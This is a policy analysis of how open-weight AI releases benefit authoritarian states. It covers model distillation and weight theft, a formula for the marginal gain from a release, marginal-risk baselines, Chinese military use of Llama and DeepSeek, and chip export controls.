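Uren expects American countermeasures to have a limited effect, because too many people are making money from the trade. Uren thinks the June order on Mythos and Fable would probably have stopped Chinese distillation of those models, but only because it stopped nearly everyone from using them. The government lifted the order at the end of the month. Punishing individual companies might work better, and Anthropic has pointed out that Alibaba's listing in New York makes it answerable to American regulators.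 But the Trump administration had planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, and held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

### Stealing the weights

In his best-known argument for publishing weights, Mark Zuckerberg assumes that hostile governments will get them anyway. He made the argument in July 2024, in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay that accompanied Llama 3.1. He was responding to people who wanted American companies to keep their models closed so that China couldn't have them. Zuckerberg wrote that this would fail because America's adversaries are very good at espionage, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies are badly prepared to prevent a theft. He argued that a few large companies and hostile states would then have the models, while start-ups and universities went without.

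Theft has an advantage over distillation because the thief gets the whole model, but the documented cases are less dramatic than Zuckerberg's argument suggests. The Llama leak is weak evidence of how safe weights would be on a well-guarded server, because Meta had been sending them to outside researchers. In 2024 American prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer over AI trade secrets shared with two Chinese companies, a case that Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions. That case shows what an insider can take from a large company, though the secrets were about Google's computing systems and not a model's weights. A spy agency that had stolen a frontier model would try to hide the theft, so the lack of a clear public case isn't very reassuring.

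Stealing guarded weights takes a capable intelligence service or a well-placed insider. China and Russia are the most likely to succeed, and Iran and North Korea might. They would have to steal new weights every few months to keep up, and they would need chips to run them. Few small dictatorships could do any of this, so Zuckerberg's argument doesn't really apply to them.

Even for China, the risk of theft is a weaker argument for open release than Zuckerberg needs. If a spy agency has an even chance of stealing a given model within a year of its completion, publishing the model makes access certain and reduces the wait to hours. The risk of theft is a good reason not to rely on secrecy for ever, but secrecy can still delay or prevent access.

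Llama's history is also some evidence against Zuckerberg's argument. Chinese developers built on it in 2023 and 2024, which suggests that they had nothing better available, stolen or otherwise. Chinese military researchers also used Llama before they moved to DeepSeek, which makes it less likely that China's spies had better models and just didn't share them with start-ups.

### The delay that remains

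The natural reply to Zuckerberg is that democracies still gain a useful delay if authoritarian governments can get only a late, expensive or inferior substitute. The length of the delay depends on what one compares.

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, a figure that Mahmood (2026) cited in testimony to a House committee. That estimate compares Chinese and American models, whether open or closed. Epoch AI also reports a four-month lag for the period since January 2026, but this is the lag of open models behind closed ones. The best open models are now Chinese, so the two comparisons involve many of the same models, but the difference between the figures doesn't show that China gained three months. Both figures are based on test scores, and a distilled model, which is trained on another model's answers,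 may do better on tests than on unfamiliar work. Kratsios hinted at this in April when he wrote that distilled models "appear to match" American ones.

In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that the best American model it tested solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. Kimi K3 was released after that, so the gap may be quite different now. It has probably narrowed in hacking, since the House committee says it is no longer safe to assume that Chinese models are six months behind there.

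Two of Anthropic's observations support the view that keeping a model closed delays others in obtaining its capabilities. Zhipu failed to get what it wanted from Fable, and Anthropic saw no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which the public can't use. Anthropic might have missed some attempts, and it wouldn't necessarily know about a theft. The delay was short in any case. By September, about five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model was comparable to it at building complete exploits, according to the House committee.

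Zuckerberg was therefore right that closed models would not keep capable AI from China for long, though so far China has obtained it more through its own engineers and fake accounts than through stolen weights. The reply is right about the few most advanced models, which China would get several months sooner if they were released today. Releasing American models weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro would save China hardly any time.

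### Russia, Iran and states with no frontier developer

An open release should help a government most when it can't build a comparable model itself, and Russian and Iranian developers have built on foreign models. Yandex, Russia's largest search company, said in 2025 that it had started training YandexGPT 5 Pro from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen. T-Bank, a large Russian bank, also built its T-pro models on Qwen. Sber, the state-controlled bank behind GigaChat, says it trained its largest model from scratch, but the design closely follows DeepSeek's V3. Foreign models therefore seem to have reduced the compute that Yandex and T-Bank needed and the research that Sber needed.

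In Iran, the company Part AI built its Persian model Dorna on Meta's Llama 3 in 2024, and researchers at the University of Tehran had already adapted Llama 2 to make PersianMind. These examples show that an American release can save Iranian developers the most expensive part of the work, but both models are small and civilian, so they aren't evidence that Iran's security services gained anything. The developers may not have needed an American model, since Mistral and Alibaba had also published small models by the time Llama 3 came out. Iranian developers could have started from those, though the results would have been somewhat worse.

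Since then, the most useful foreign models for Russia and Iran have probably been Chinese. If Meta or Amazon stopped publishing weights, Yandex could keep using Qwen. A change in Chinese policy is a greater risk to Russian and Iranian developers, since neither country has shown that it can train a frontier model alone.

Poorer states depend even more on what others publish, but they may lack the hardware to run a model as large as Kimi K3. American, French and Chinese developers have already published so many smaller models that one more would make little difference.

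## How much a release adds, and to whom

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives a formula for the marginal gain from a release. The paper starts from the premise that keeping a model closed delays only people who have no other way to get something like it. If hostile governments have more alternatives than the people defending against them, withholding the model may mostly delay the defenders.

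### The formula

Commey describes each actor with two numbers. The substitute rate, λ (lambda), measures how quickly the actor would get an adequate substitute if the developer kept the model closed. The average wait is 1/λ years, so a rate of 2 means six months and a rate of 0.5 means two years. The other number, q, measures how useful the capability is to the actor.

Commey assumes that an actor without a substitute has the same chance of getting one each week, however long it has been trying. The chance that it still has none after t years is then e^(−λt).

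Suppose the developer publishes the model today. In t years the actor certainly has the capability, which is worth q. Without the release, it would have had a substitute with probability 1 − e^(−λt), worth q × (1 − e^(−λt)) on average. The release adds the difference:

gain = q − q × (1 − e^(−λt)) = q·e^(−λt)

In words, the marginal gain is the model's usefulness multiplied by the chance that the actor would still have been without a substitute.

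If an actor has several independent routes to a substitute, the rates for those routes add up. A state that could steal a model at a rate of 0.3, distil one at 0.7 and build one at 1.0 has a total rate of 2. An extra route reduces what a release adds, even if that route is unreliable. The rates depend on the task. A model that finds software flaws may be no substitute for one that can carry out a whole intrusion, so the same government may have a high rate for one capability and a low rate for another.

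### A worked example

The rates in this table are invented. The table covers three authoritarian states and one user in a democracy, and sets q at 1 for all four. The democratic user's rate of 0.7 is the one Commey assumes for defenders.

| Actor | λ | Average wait | Gain at 3 months | Gain at 1 year | Gain at 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with many routes | 2 | 6 months | 0.61 | 0.14 | below 0.01 |
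| State with few routes | 0.5 | 2 years | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| State with almost no routes | 0.1 | 10 years | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| User in a democracy | 0.7 | 17 months | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

The authoritarian state with the most routes to a substitute gains least. After one year, it would have had a 0.86 probability of holding one anyway, so the release adds only 0.14. The democratic user gains 0.50, more than that state but less than the other two. The same release can therefore help a democracy more than it helps one authoritarian state but less than it helps another.

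The gain from a release also depends on when it is measured. After three months, the gain is 0.61 even for the state with many routes, so a release could still help it considerably with work in which a few months matter. After three years, that state's gain is almost zero.

When a model is equally useful to everyone, whoever would have waited longer gains more. When it isn't, the democratic user (D) gains more than the hostile state (S) only if

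q_D / q_S > e^(−(λ_S − λ_D)t)

After one year, the right-hand side is 0.27 for the state with many routes, so the democratic user gains more than that state if the model is more than 27% as useful to the user as to the state. For the state with almost no routes, it is 1.82, so the model would have to be more than 1.82 times as useful to the democratic user as to the state.

Commey gives two counterexamples to the idea that release always favours defenders. In the first, the adversary finds substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and the defender at 1.5. After a year, release adds 0.82 for the adversary and 0.22 for the defender, or 3.7 times as much for the adversary. In the second, the adversary finds substitutes four times as fast as the defender (2 against 0.5), but the capability is five times as useful to it. Release then adds 0.68 for the adversary and 0.61 for the defender, even though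 the adversary would have had a shorter wait for a substitute without the release.

Differences in usefulness probably matter a lot for poor states. A state without chips or engineers will be slow to find a substitute, but it will also get less out of a model it downloads. If q is only 0.1 for the state with almost no routes, its gain after a year falls from 0.90 to 0.09, less than the 0.14 that the state with many routes gains. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues similarly that, among malicious actors in general, mainly well-resourced ones could misuse the largest open models, because these take so much compute and expertise to run and fine-tune. Some of its authors work for Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), which publishes such models and has an interest in the conclusion. The hardware that Kimi K3 needs does support the argument, but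 it is much weaker for a model that runs on a laptop.

### States that already have a substitute

A release adds nothing to a state that already has an adequate substitute. Commey points out that keeping the model closed then deprives only defenders of a tool. China is roughly in this position when an American company publishes a model weaker than the best Chinese ones, and so is Iran if it can run the Chinese models.

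Secrecy may still be right in such a case because a release also helps people other than the state. Commey calls scammers and other low-skilled attackers "opportunistic" adversaries. They have almost no routes of their own, so a release gives them nearly the full q. Under Commey's rule, publication is better if its yearly benefits, minus the yearly harm from extra misuse, exceed the discount rate times the one-time loss from an irreversible release. At the paper's discount rate of 0.35, publication would need more than 3.5 units of net benefit every year to outweigh a one-time loss of 10 units.

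Chinese open releases are a route available to nearly everyone. Suppose an American company publishes a frontier model, and a comparable Chinese open model would otherwise have arrived after four months on average, the lag Epoch AI reports for open models. That adds 3 to every rate in the worked example and multiplies every one-year gain by about 0.05. The state with almost no routes would gain 0.045 instead of 0.90, and the democratic user 0.025 instead of 0.50. The order of the gains would stay the same. At three months the gains would still be about half as large as in the table, so most of the release's effect would come in its first few months.

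### Four ways to release a model

Commey also scored four release policies. Each score is the total benefit over time, minus the harm and a one-time penalty for losses that are hard to reverse. Commey first scored the policies with one set of baseline values, then with 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, spread evenly across ranges Commey had chosen. Commey then counted how often each policy scored highest across those combinations.

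| Policy | What the developer does | Baseline score | Best in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | Publishes at once, with default safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Defenders first | Gives selected defenders the model, then publishes it | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | Keeps the model on servers and decides who can use it | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Publishes at once, with few safeguards | −1.955 | 6.8% |

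The percentages show how much of Commey's chosen space of assumptions favours each policy, and they are not probabilities. Controlled access won in only 7.7% of cases when Commey narrowed the ranges, and in 32.3% when Commey widened them, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. The share for minimally restricted weights went from 0.5% to 10.6%. Some wins were also very narrow, especially for the defenders-first policy, which won 118 of its 642 cases by less than 0.01.

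How quickly adversaries find substitutes affects the result, but other assumptions matter at least as much. Controlled access won in 25.3% of cases when adversaries' substitution speed was in the slowest quarter of its range and 12.9% when it was in the fastest. Its share rose from 2.5% to 38.2% as opportunistic misuse went from the lowest quarter of its range to the highest, and fell from 31.5% to 6.5% as the general benefits of openness increased. Someone who expects opportunistic misuse, such as scams, to do a lot of damage could therefore accept everything Commey says about hostile states and still want the model kept closed.

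Default safeguards do well in this comparison even though Commey assumes that a capable adversary can remove them. They deter casual misuse, though they also burden legitimate users somewhat. They do almost nothing in the rivalry between states, since any serious intelligence service is a capable adversary.

The defenders-first policy works only if the chosen defenders have their protection in place before the adversary finds a substitute and before the public release. With Commey's baseline values, the chance of that is about 72%. But if defenders take two years on average and the adversary three months, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time, and a longer one cannot raise that above one in nine.

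Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, are more confident about giving defenders the AI model first. In their model of cyber conflict, an attacker needs only a working exploit, while a defender has to build a patch, test it and wait for people to install it. The defender therefore does better only if its AI model is ahead of the attacker's. They find that early release to defenders is best across the range of values they tried, which were based on estimates from a panel of language models. But they assume that withholding an AI model from everyone keeps both sides at the previous generation. This may be reasonable for a small criminal gang, but it describes China poorly. Commey's version, in which the adversary can get a substitute elsewhere, fits states better.

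### Problems with the model

Nobody has measured the rates. Commey calls the inputs illustrative and lists six quantities that researchers would need to measure, including how long capable adversaries and ordinary defenders each take to get an adequate substitute. The published lags between open and closed models don't supply these numbers, because they only show when a comparable model came out. Governments rarely publish when a particular ministry or hospital had one working. Researchers can use the formula to identify which facts matter, but not yet to calculate how much an actual state gained from a release.

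The assumption that every week is equally likely to bring a substitute is also doubtful. A Chinese laboratory ten months into training a model is closer to having a substitute than one that started yesterday. If China matched each American model after exactly four months, a release would give it the full q for those four months and nothing afterwards. For the same average wait, the formula spreads the gain over a much longer period, so it understates the gain in the first four months and overstates it afterwards.

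Commey's formula treats access as all-or-nothing. Suppose that China's best model scores 90 on some scale and an American company publishes one that scores 100, so China gains 10 points. The formula can count the older model as an adequate substitute, which makes the gain zero, or as no substitute, which makes the gain the full value of the new model. Zero is wrong when a government needs those last 10 points, and the full value is badly wrong for most purposes. Commey acknowledges the problem and suggests including several levels of access. Because China usually has models only a little behind the best, comparing model scores may be more informative than a waiting time.

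Delays after the download also matter. Commey's baseline assumes that everyone can use a published model immediately. When Commey relaxed this assumption, immediate safeguarded release beat the defenders-first policy only if defenders got the model working before capable adversaries did. An adversary such as a large army with its own data centres might well be faster than a defender such as a town council.

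The most serious problem with applying Commey's model to democracies and authoritarian states is that its "defenders" are the many organisations and software maintainers who protect computer systems in any country, rather than democracies. A Russian bank patching its servers is a defender. American and British intelligence services are not much like the slow, poorly equipped defenders in Commey's model, since they can probably get a closed AI model from its developer. Commey's adversaries also include criminal groups and well-funded competitors, as well as state agencies.

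The scores for the four policies also measure the welfare of society as a whole, not of each country separately. A policy could score well by bringing large benefits to people everywhere and still reduce the American lead over China. The formula for the gain is easier to adapt, because anyone can apply it to both a democratic ministry and an authoritarian one. The 43.6% figure is very little evidence of which side benefits more.

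### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Commey's formula develops one part of an older idea, marginal risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that people should judge open models by the risk they add to what closed models and older technology already make possible. For example, an open model that gives accurate information about a dangerous virus adds little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia.

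Their framework has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Show what open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. Those six hadn't shown an increase in risk, though their conclusions could still be right. In their own analyses, Kapoor and colleagues found that open models added little to the danger from automated searches for software flaws, but a lot to the danger from fake sexual images of real people. The judgement about software flaws dates from early 2024, when models were much worse at finding them.

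Commey's substitute rate puts a number on what an actor would have had anyway, and the first step explains why each actor needs its own rate. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the benefits of release or the downsides of withholding it. Commey's scores include both, but with assumed values. Neither approach deals directly with relative advantage.

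The answer also depends heavily on the baseline with which the release is compared. In its 2024 report, NTIA counted only the risks and benefits that future open models would add to those of open models already published. OpenAI did something similar before it released gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with closed models and with three open ones, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. All three open models were Chinese, so an American company was judging its own release partly by comparison with Chinese ones.

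Critics worry that the baseline rises with every release. If each developer compares its model only with the latest one, every step may look small while the total danger grows. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six AI companies had safety policies that referred to competitors' models in this way. They add that a company often can't tell how capable a competitor's model is or how well its safeguards work. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparing each open release with the previous one "a slippery slope". NTIA also warned that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to publish another.

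The right baseline depends on who is deciding and what they can control. Suppose ten open releases each improve on the last by 5 points. Each adds only 5 points to what a state with no laboratory of its own can download, but together they add 50. A company deciding whether to release one of these models should count the 5, while a government that could stop all ten should count the 50. The US government could stop only the American ones, so its baseline has to include whatever Chinese companies will publish.

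## Military and intelligence use of open models

The conversion premise, that a hostile government can turn a model into working capability, is easiest to test on China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). PLA researchers publish in academic journals and file patents, and PLA units advertise many of their purchases online. These records are good evidence of which models the PLA has wanted, but much weaker evidence that any model has made it more effective.

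### ChatBIT

The best-known example is ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence that Chinese researchers built on Meta's Llama. Zhang, Li and colleagues described it in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (2024), published in a journal of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Three of the six authors worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one at Minzu University and two at the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's leading research body. The "open-source intelligence" in the title means intelligence from public material, such as news reports and social media, and does not refer to open-source software.

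The researchers thought existing language models made up too many facts for this work. They collected about 100,000 records of dialogue on military subjects from the internet and used them to fine-tune a 13-billion-parameter Llama model.

Accounts differ on which Llama model ChatBIT was built on. In *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, the November 2024 Reuters story that made ChatBIT famous, Pomfret and Pang wrote that it was Llama 2 13B, released in February 2023. This can't be right, because Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) gives Llama 2's release date as 18 July. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, also links ChatBIT to Llama 2 but cites Meta's paper on the first Llama. Zhang and colleagues themselves name LLaMA-13B, which belongs to the first Llama release. It was about sixteen months old when their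 paper came out, and Meta had already released a better model.

### The comparison with GPT-4

Pomfret and Pang reported that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were "roughly 90% as capable" as OpenAI's GPT-4. Cheung explains that the 90% figure describes Vicuna-13B, another Llama-based chatbot, which Zhang and colleagues used for comparison. The figure is therefore not evidence that the PLA had nearly matched GPT-4 with a small American model.

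Even for Vicuna, the figure is a comparison with the ordinary ChatGPT of early 2023, not with GPT-4. The Vicuna Team (2023), a group of mostly American university researchers, gave several chatbots 80 questions and had GPT-4 grade the answers. Vicuna scored 638 points, 92% of ChatGPT's 693. The team called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code or mathematics.

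ChatBIT's results were modest. It beat Vicuna by 2.4 points on BLEU and by 1.6 to 3.2 points on three versions of ROUGE. Both measures count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer, so an answer with one wrong date can score very well and a correct answer in different words can score badly. Fine-tuning on military dialogues would probably make a model's answers more like the reference answers even if they were no more accurate. Cheung describes two questions that ChatBIT answered better than Vicuna, one of them about the US Army Research Laboratory, but these were the developers' own examples and are weak evidence for Cheung's view that ChatBIT appears to be "a powerful model".

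Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that the 100,000 records used to fine-tune ChatBIT were "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of word fragments used to train most models. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because it compares fine-tuning with the original training, and fine-tuning on a small dataset can clearly change a model's behaviour a lot. The Vicuna Team fine-tuned a Llama model on only 70,000 conversations, with about $300 of computing, and raised its score from 513 to 694 in a test graded by GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues didn't say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service, which is a better reason for doubt.

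### The licence and Meta's reply

Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* allowed only non-commercial research and forbade use for "military purposes". This did not stop researchers from building ChatBIT on LLaMA. They may never have agreed to the licence, since they could have used a leaked copy of the model. Meta told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised, but the company had little power to prevent such use.

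Meta also argued that the case didn't matter. *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024) quotes the company calling the role of "a single, and outdated, version" of an American model irrelevant. Meta said this was because China was investing more than $1 trillion to overtake the United States in technology, and Chinese companies were releasing open models at least as fast as American ones.

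Meta had an obvious interest in making this claim, but good evidence supports the part about Chinese models. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, found that the Chinese contractor DataExa was showing a military intelligence chatbot based on ChatGLM, a Chinese open model, in November 2023, seven months before the ChatBIT paper. Geng Guotong, who co-wrote that paper, later applied with colleagues for a patent on software that turns English websites into Chinese news briefs. The application mentions Llama, the European-led model BLOOM and three Chinese models, and the inventors apparently thought any of them might work.

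Engineers at AVIC, a state aircraft maker, also used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, while a second program adjusted the jamming from moment to moment. Cheung reports that this raised the score in their simulation by 25 to 31%. The result is better evidence of conversion than ChatBIT because the engineers measured performance at a military task, although they designed the simulation and its scoring themselves.

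Military researchers have also used closed models. Haver describes a patent application from the PLA's War Research Institute that proposed fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's interface. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a review of more than 80 papers and patents, found that researchers had used answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese systems for defence.

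### From Llama to DeepSeek

PLA units began asking for DeepSeek's models by name in February 2025, about a month after the company published R1. By late May, Haver had found over 150 references to DeepSeek in the purchasing records of the PLA and the defence industry, some of them in the same documents. In October, Reuters reported seeing a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated use of DeepSeek, and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, counted dozens over six months, but pointed out that these were a tiny share of the notices on the PLA's purchasing site, which carries about 25,000 a day.

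The PLA has since shown interest in most of the leading Chinese open models. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the House Homeland Security Committee's November report traces this interest to an October 2024 notice seeking Zhipu's GLM models for use on a military office network. In January 2026, the PLA sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) adds that the PLA has explored Kimi and MiniMax models for writing software on isolated internal networks.

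Open weights are especially useful on isolated networks, because a unit can install the model without connecting to its developer. But the Chinese government could probably make a Chinese company install a closed model there too, so for the PLA, the main advantage of Chinese companies' open models may be convenience. A small contractor can download one and start work without negotiating with anyone.

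The move away from American models is also less complete than the models' names suggest. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for chips to run "DeepSeek-70B", according to McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter version of R1 is Meta's Llama 3.3, fine-tuned on R1's answers, so the laboratory was probably planning to use an American model under a Chinese name. It had an alternative, since it also asked to run a Qwen model. Still, this is a more recent case than ChatBIT of an American release saving Chinese developers some work.

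PLA writers are divided about DeepSeek. Supporters say that it needs less computing power, runs on Chinese chips and could work aboard drones or help commanders follow electronic warfare. The Jamestown Foundation also found sceptics, including some defence researchers who reported that its response times varied, that results were hard to reproduce on a disrupted network and that tests had used too few cases. Writers at an artillery academy thought R1 was too large for small unmanned vehicles. They preferred the "more compact" V3, but complained that it sometimes gave dangerous tactical advice, such as over-aggressive target assignments. R1 and V3 have the same number of parameters, so these writers either meant a smaller version or didn't know the models very well.

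### What purchasing records can prove

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), published by CSET, is the largest public study of PLA purchasing. The researchers collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 and closely examined those on command, intelligence, surveillance, cyber operations and targeting. The PLA wanted software to predict unrest from news and social media, find ships and submarines, make deepfakes and control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. Many budgets were small, contractors often had three to six months to finish, and none of the requests was for a major weapons system. The researchers conclude that many of the requests were experiments from which the PLA may have expected little.

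Most of the requests came before DeepSeek was well known, and "AI-related" covers robots, cameras and sensor software as well as language models. An open language model would be little help in detecting a submarine's sound, for instance. Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by technique, so the 9,000 requests reflect the PLA's interest in AI generally rather than its use of open-weight models.

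They also say that the requests are not enough to establish whether anyone produced a workable system that the PLA adopted. Other records provide a little more evidence. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that drives itself at up to 50 kilometres an hour. Chinese officials promoted it as powered by DeepSeek, but DeepSeek's R1 model had been public for only a few weeks, so it may have been a late addition to a vehicle that already worked. TRS, a Chinese software company, wrote in its 2024 annual report that "multiple defense departments" and two PLA universities were customers for its intelligence model. Haver found that TRS had built the underlying system partly on DeepSeek.

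| Evidence | Example | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article | ChatBIT | Researchers built a prototype | Whether any analyst used it |
| Tender | Chips for "DeepSeek-70B" | A laboratory wanted them | Whether anyone delivered them |
| Bidding result | A disease-warning system using generative AI | A supplier probably won the work | Whether the system gives useful warnings |
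| Supplier's annual report | TRS's intelligence model | Military customers bought something | Whether their intelligence improved |
| Public unveiling | Norinco's P60 | The vehicle exists | What DeepSeek does in it |

The TRS case is the best evidence here that someone turned an open model into a product the PLA uses, but the scale was small. TRS's whole open-source intelligence business, of which the model was one part, earned about $3.4 million in 2024.

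Public records can make Chinese military use of open models look more or less advanced than it is. Haver warns that suppliers have an incentive to exaggerate. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters couldn't verify this, and the speed wouldn't help a commander if the assessments were wrong. At the same time, the PLA presumably keeps its most important systems secret, so the lack of a public example of a fielded weapon doesn't show that none exists. The Chinese military certainly uses open models, probably routinely in some offices, but the evidence that this has improved its combat performance is very weak.

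### What an army needs besides the weights

Commey's paper on withholding models distinguishes access to a model from useful access, a distinction that applies well to armies. When a model needs as much computing power as Kimi K3, users have useful access only once they also have everything else the model requires.

Hardware is the easiest of these to estimate. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for K3. The PLA laboratory that wanted "DeepSeek-70B" asked for 16 Nvidia H100s. At 80 gigabytes each, they would hold 1.28 terabytes, less than the 1.56 terabytes of K3's weights alone. DataExa's largest military model, with 130 billion parameters, apparently needs only six of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips, according to China Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*. Each of these has 64 gigabytes, so it would take 25 just to store K3's weights.

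A large army can easily find 64 chips for a headquarters, but it cannot put them in a drone or a truck and may struggle to supply every regional command. The PLA will therefore probably run the best open models in a few data centres and give units near the fighting much smaller ones, since enemy jamming may cut their connection to the data centres.

The PLA also needs training data that model developers cannot publish. ChatBIT's training data came from the internet, which probably limited what the model could learn about secret subjects. A Norinco institute has patented a more ambitious method that would fine-tune ChatGLM on intercepted signals, satellite images and reports from spies. Open weights suit this method because the army can keep the secret material on its own machines. However, researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences have written that it is difficult to use state secrets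 for training and that they lack enough suitable material.

To use an open model, a military has to connect it to radars, maps and radios that were not designed for it, which is much easier for some jobs than for others. In August 2025 one PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate, answer questions, write documents and analyse flight paths. Civilian offices already use the same models to translate and write documents. Another request was for a DeepSeek system to command a group of unmanned vehicles, where a delay or an invented fact could be much more serious.

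Testing military AI is hard for an army that isn't at war. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so its engineers have to rely mainly on exercises and simulations, which may not resemble real combat. Commanders also have to know when to trust a model's output. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA is particularly interested in AI advice because its leaders doubt their own officers' judgement. Those officers might then defer to a model they can't check. Haver adds that a model trained to conform to Communist Party ideology could make intelligence analysis less objective. An army that widely adopts an open model could therefore end up making worse decisions.

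### Controlling chips instead of weights

If the PLA mostly uses Chinese models, restricting American weights will have little effect on it, but restricting chips might have more. McFaul and Bresnick argue that limiting China's access to advanced American chips would also hamper the PLA's adoption of AI. Commercial laboratories build China's best models and trained many of them on American-designed chips, so slowing DeepSeek or Alibaba would slow the PLA too. Governments also have a better chance of controlling chips than files, because chips have to be manufactured and shipped.

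The PLA also wants American chips. McFaul and Bresnick refer to hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In July 2024, one unit asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer whose operator could supply Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. Reuters found 35 patent applications from military-linked universities that mentioned the A100 and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research centre at the National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree".

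However, the patents don't show whether US export controls are working. Washington banned exports of the A100 to China in September 2022, and Reuters couldn't tell whether the universities had bought theirs before then. If they had, researchers might be getting by on old stock, as the controls intended. If they hadn't, chips are still reaching China despite the ban.

The main evidence against relying on chip controls is that the PLA can run good models without American hardware. Shanxi 100 Trust, which won one of the largest PLA contracts for DeepSeek-based systems, builds mainly on Huawei processors. Cheung, who analysed several hundred tenders from 2025, told Reuters that the PLA was increasingly using contractors that claim to use only Chinese hardware, though Reuters couldn't confirm this. Nvidia says China has "more than enough domestic chips" for all its military applications. Nvidia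 has a reason to say this, because it wants to sell more chips to China, but the PLA can plausibly find a few thousand Chinese chips for its most important work.

Running a model is much less demanding than training one. A DeepSeek model that runs on Huawei chips may still have been trained for months on Nvidia's. Chip controls might therefore slow the PLA's next model even if they can't affect the one it has. The best evidence against this claim is how well Chinese laboratories have done under the controls. Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, that sharing models openly has helped them stay close to the frontier despite a serious shortage of compute. Zhipu reportedly trains on Huawei chips already. But these laboratories might have done better still with unlimited American chips, so their success doesn't show that the controls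 have had no effect.

Chip controls seem more useful against the PLA than controls on American model weights, at least while the best open models are Chinese. But the effect of chip controls is slow and hard to measure, and it depends on a policy that keeps changing. In December 2025, for example, the Trump administration opened a way to license sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than the A100.

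### How American forces use open models

On 4 November 2024, three days after the ChatBIT story, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US national-security agencies and their contractors. Meyer doubts that this was a reaction to the story, because Meta could hardly have recruited so many partners in a weekend. The partners included Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Microsoft and Oracle. Oracle was adapting Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster, and Lockheed Martin was using it to write code and analyse data. Scale AI, a defence contractor that Meta had invested in, was fine-tuning Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities.

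Llama's licence had banned military use until then, which gave American contractors a reason to avoid a model that PLA-linked researchers were already adapting. This is a small example of the problem Commey describes, in which a restriction delays the people who obey it more than the adversary it is meant for. Meta solved it by making an exception for approved users while keeping the general ban, which is still in its 2025 licence for Llama 4.

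Meta's exception allowing American military use of Llama has probably become less valuable. When Meta switched to the proprietary Muse Spark in April 2026, contractors could keep the Llama models they had, but they could no longer count on a better one every few months. Meta resumed open releases in August, starting with small models. American forces that want a leading open model now have to choose between a Chinese one and a somewhat weaker American one, such as Amazon's Ergo.

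American defence and intelligence agencies need open models less than the PLA does, because they can buy closed ones. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* reports that Anthropic offered them Claude at about the same time as Meta opened Llama. The PLA can reach Claude only through middlemen, and sending secrets that way would be foolish. But suppliers of closed models can limit how a government uses them, and a ship or a forward base may need a model that works without a connection.

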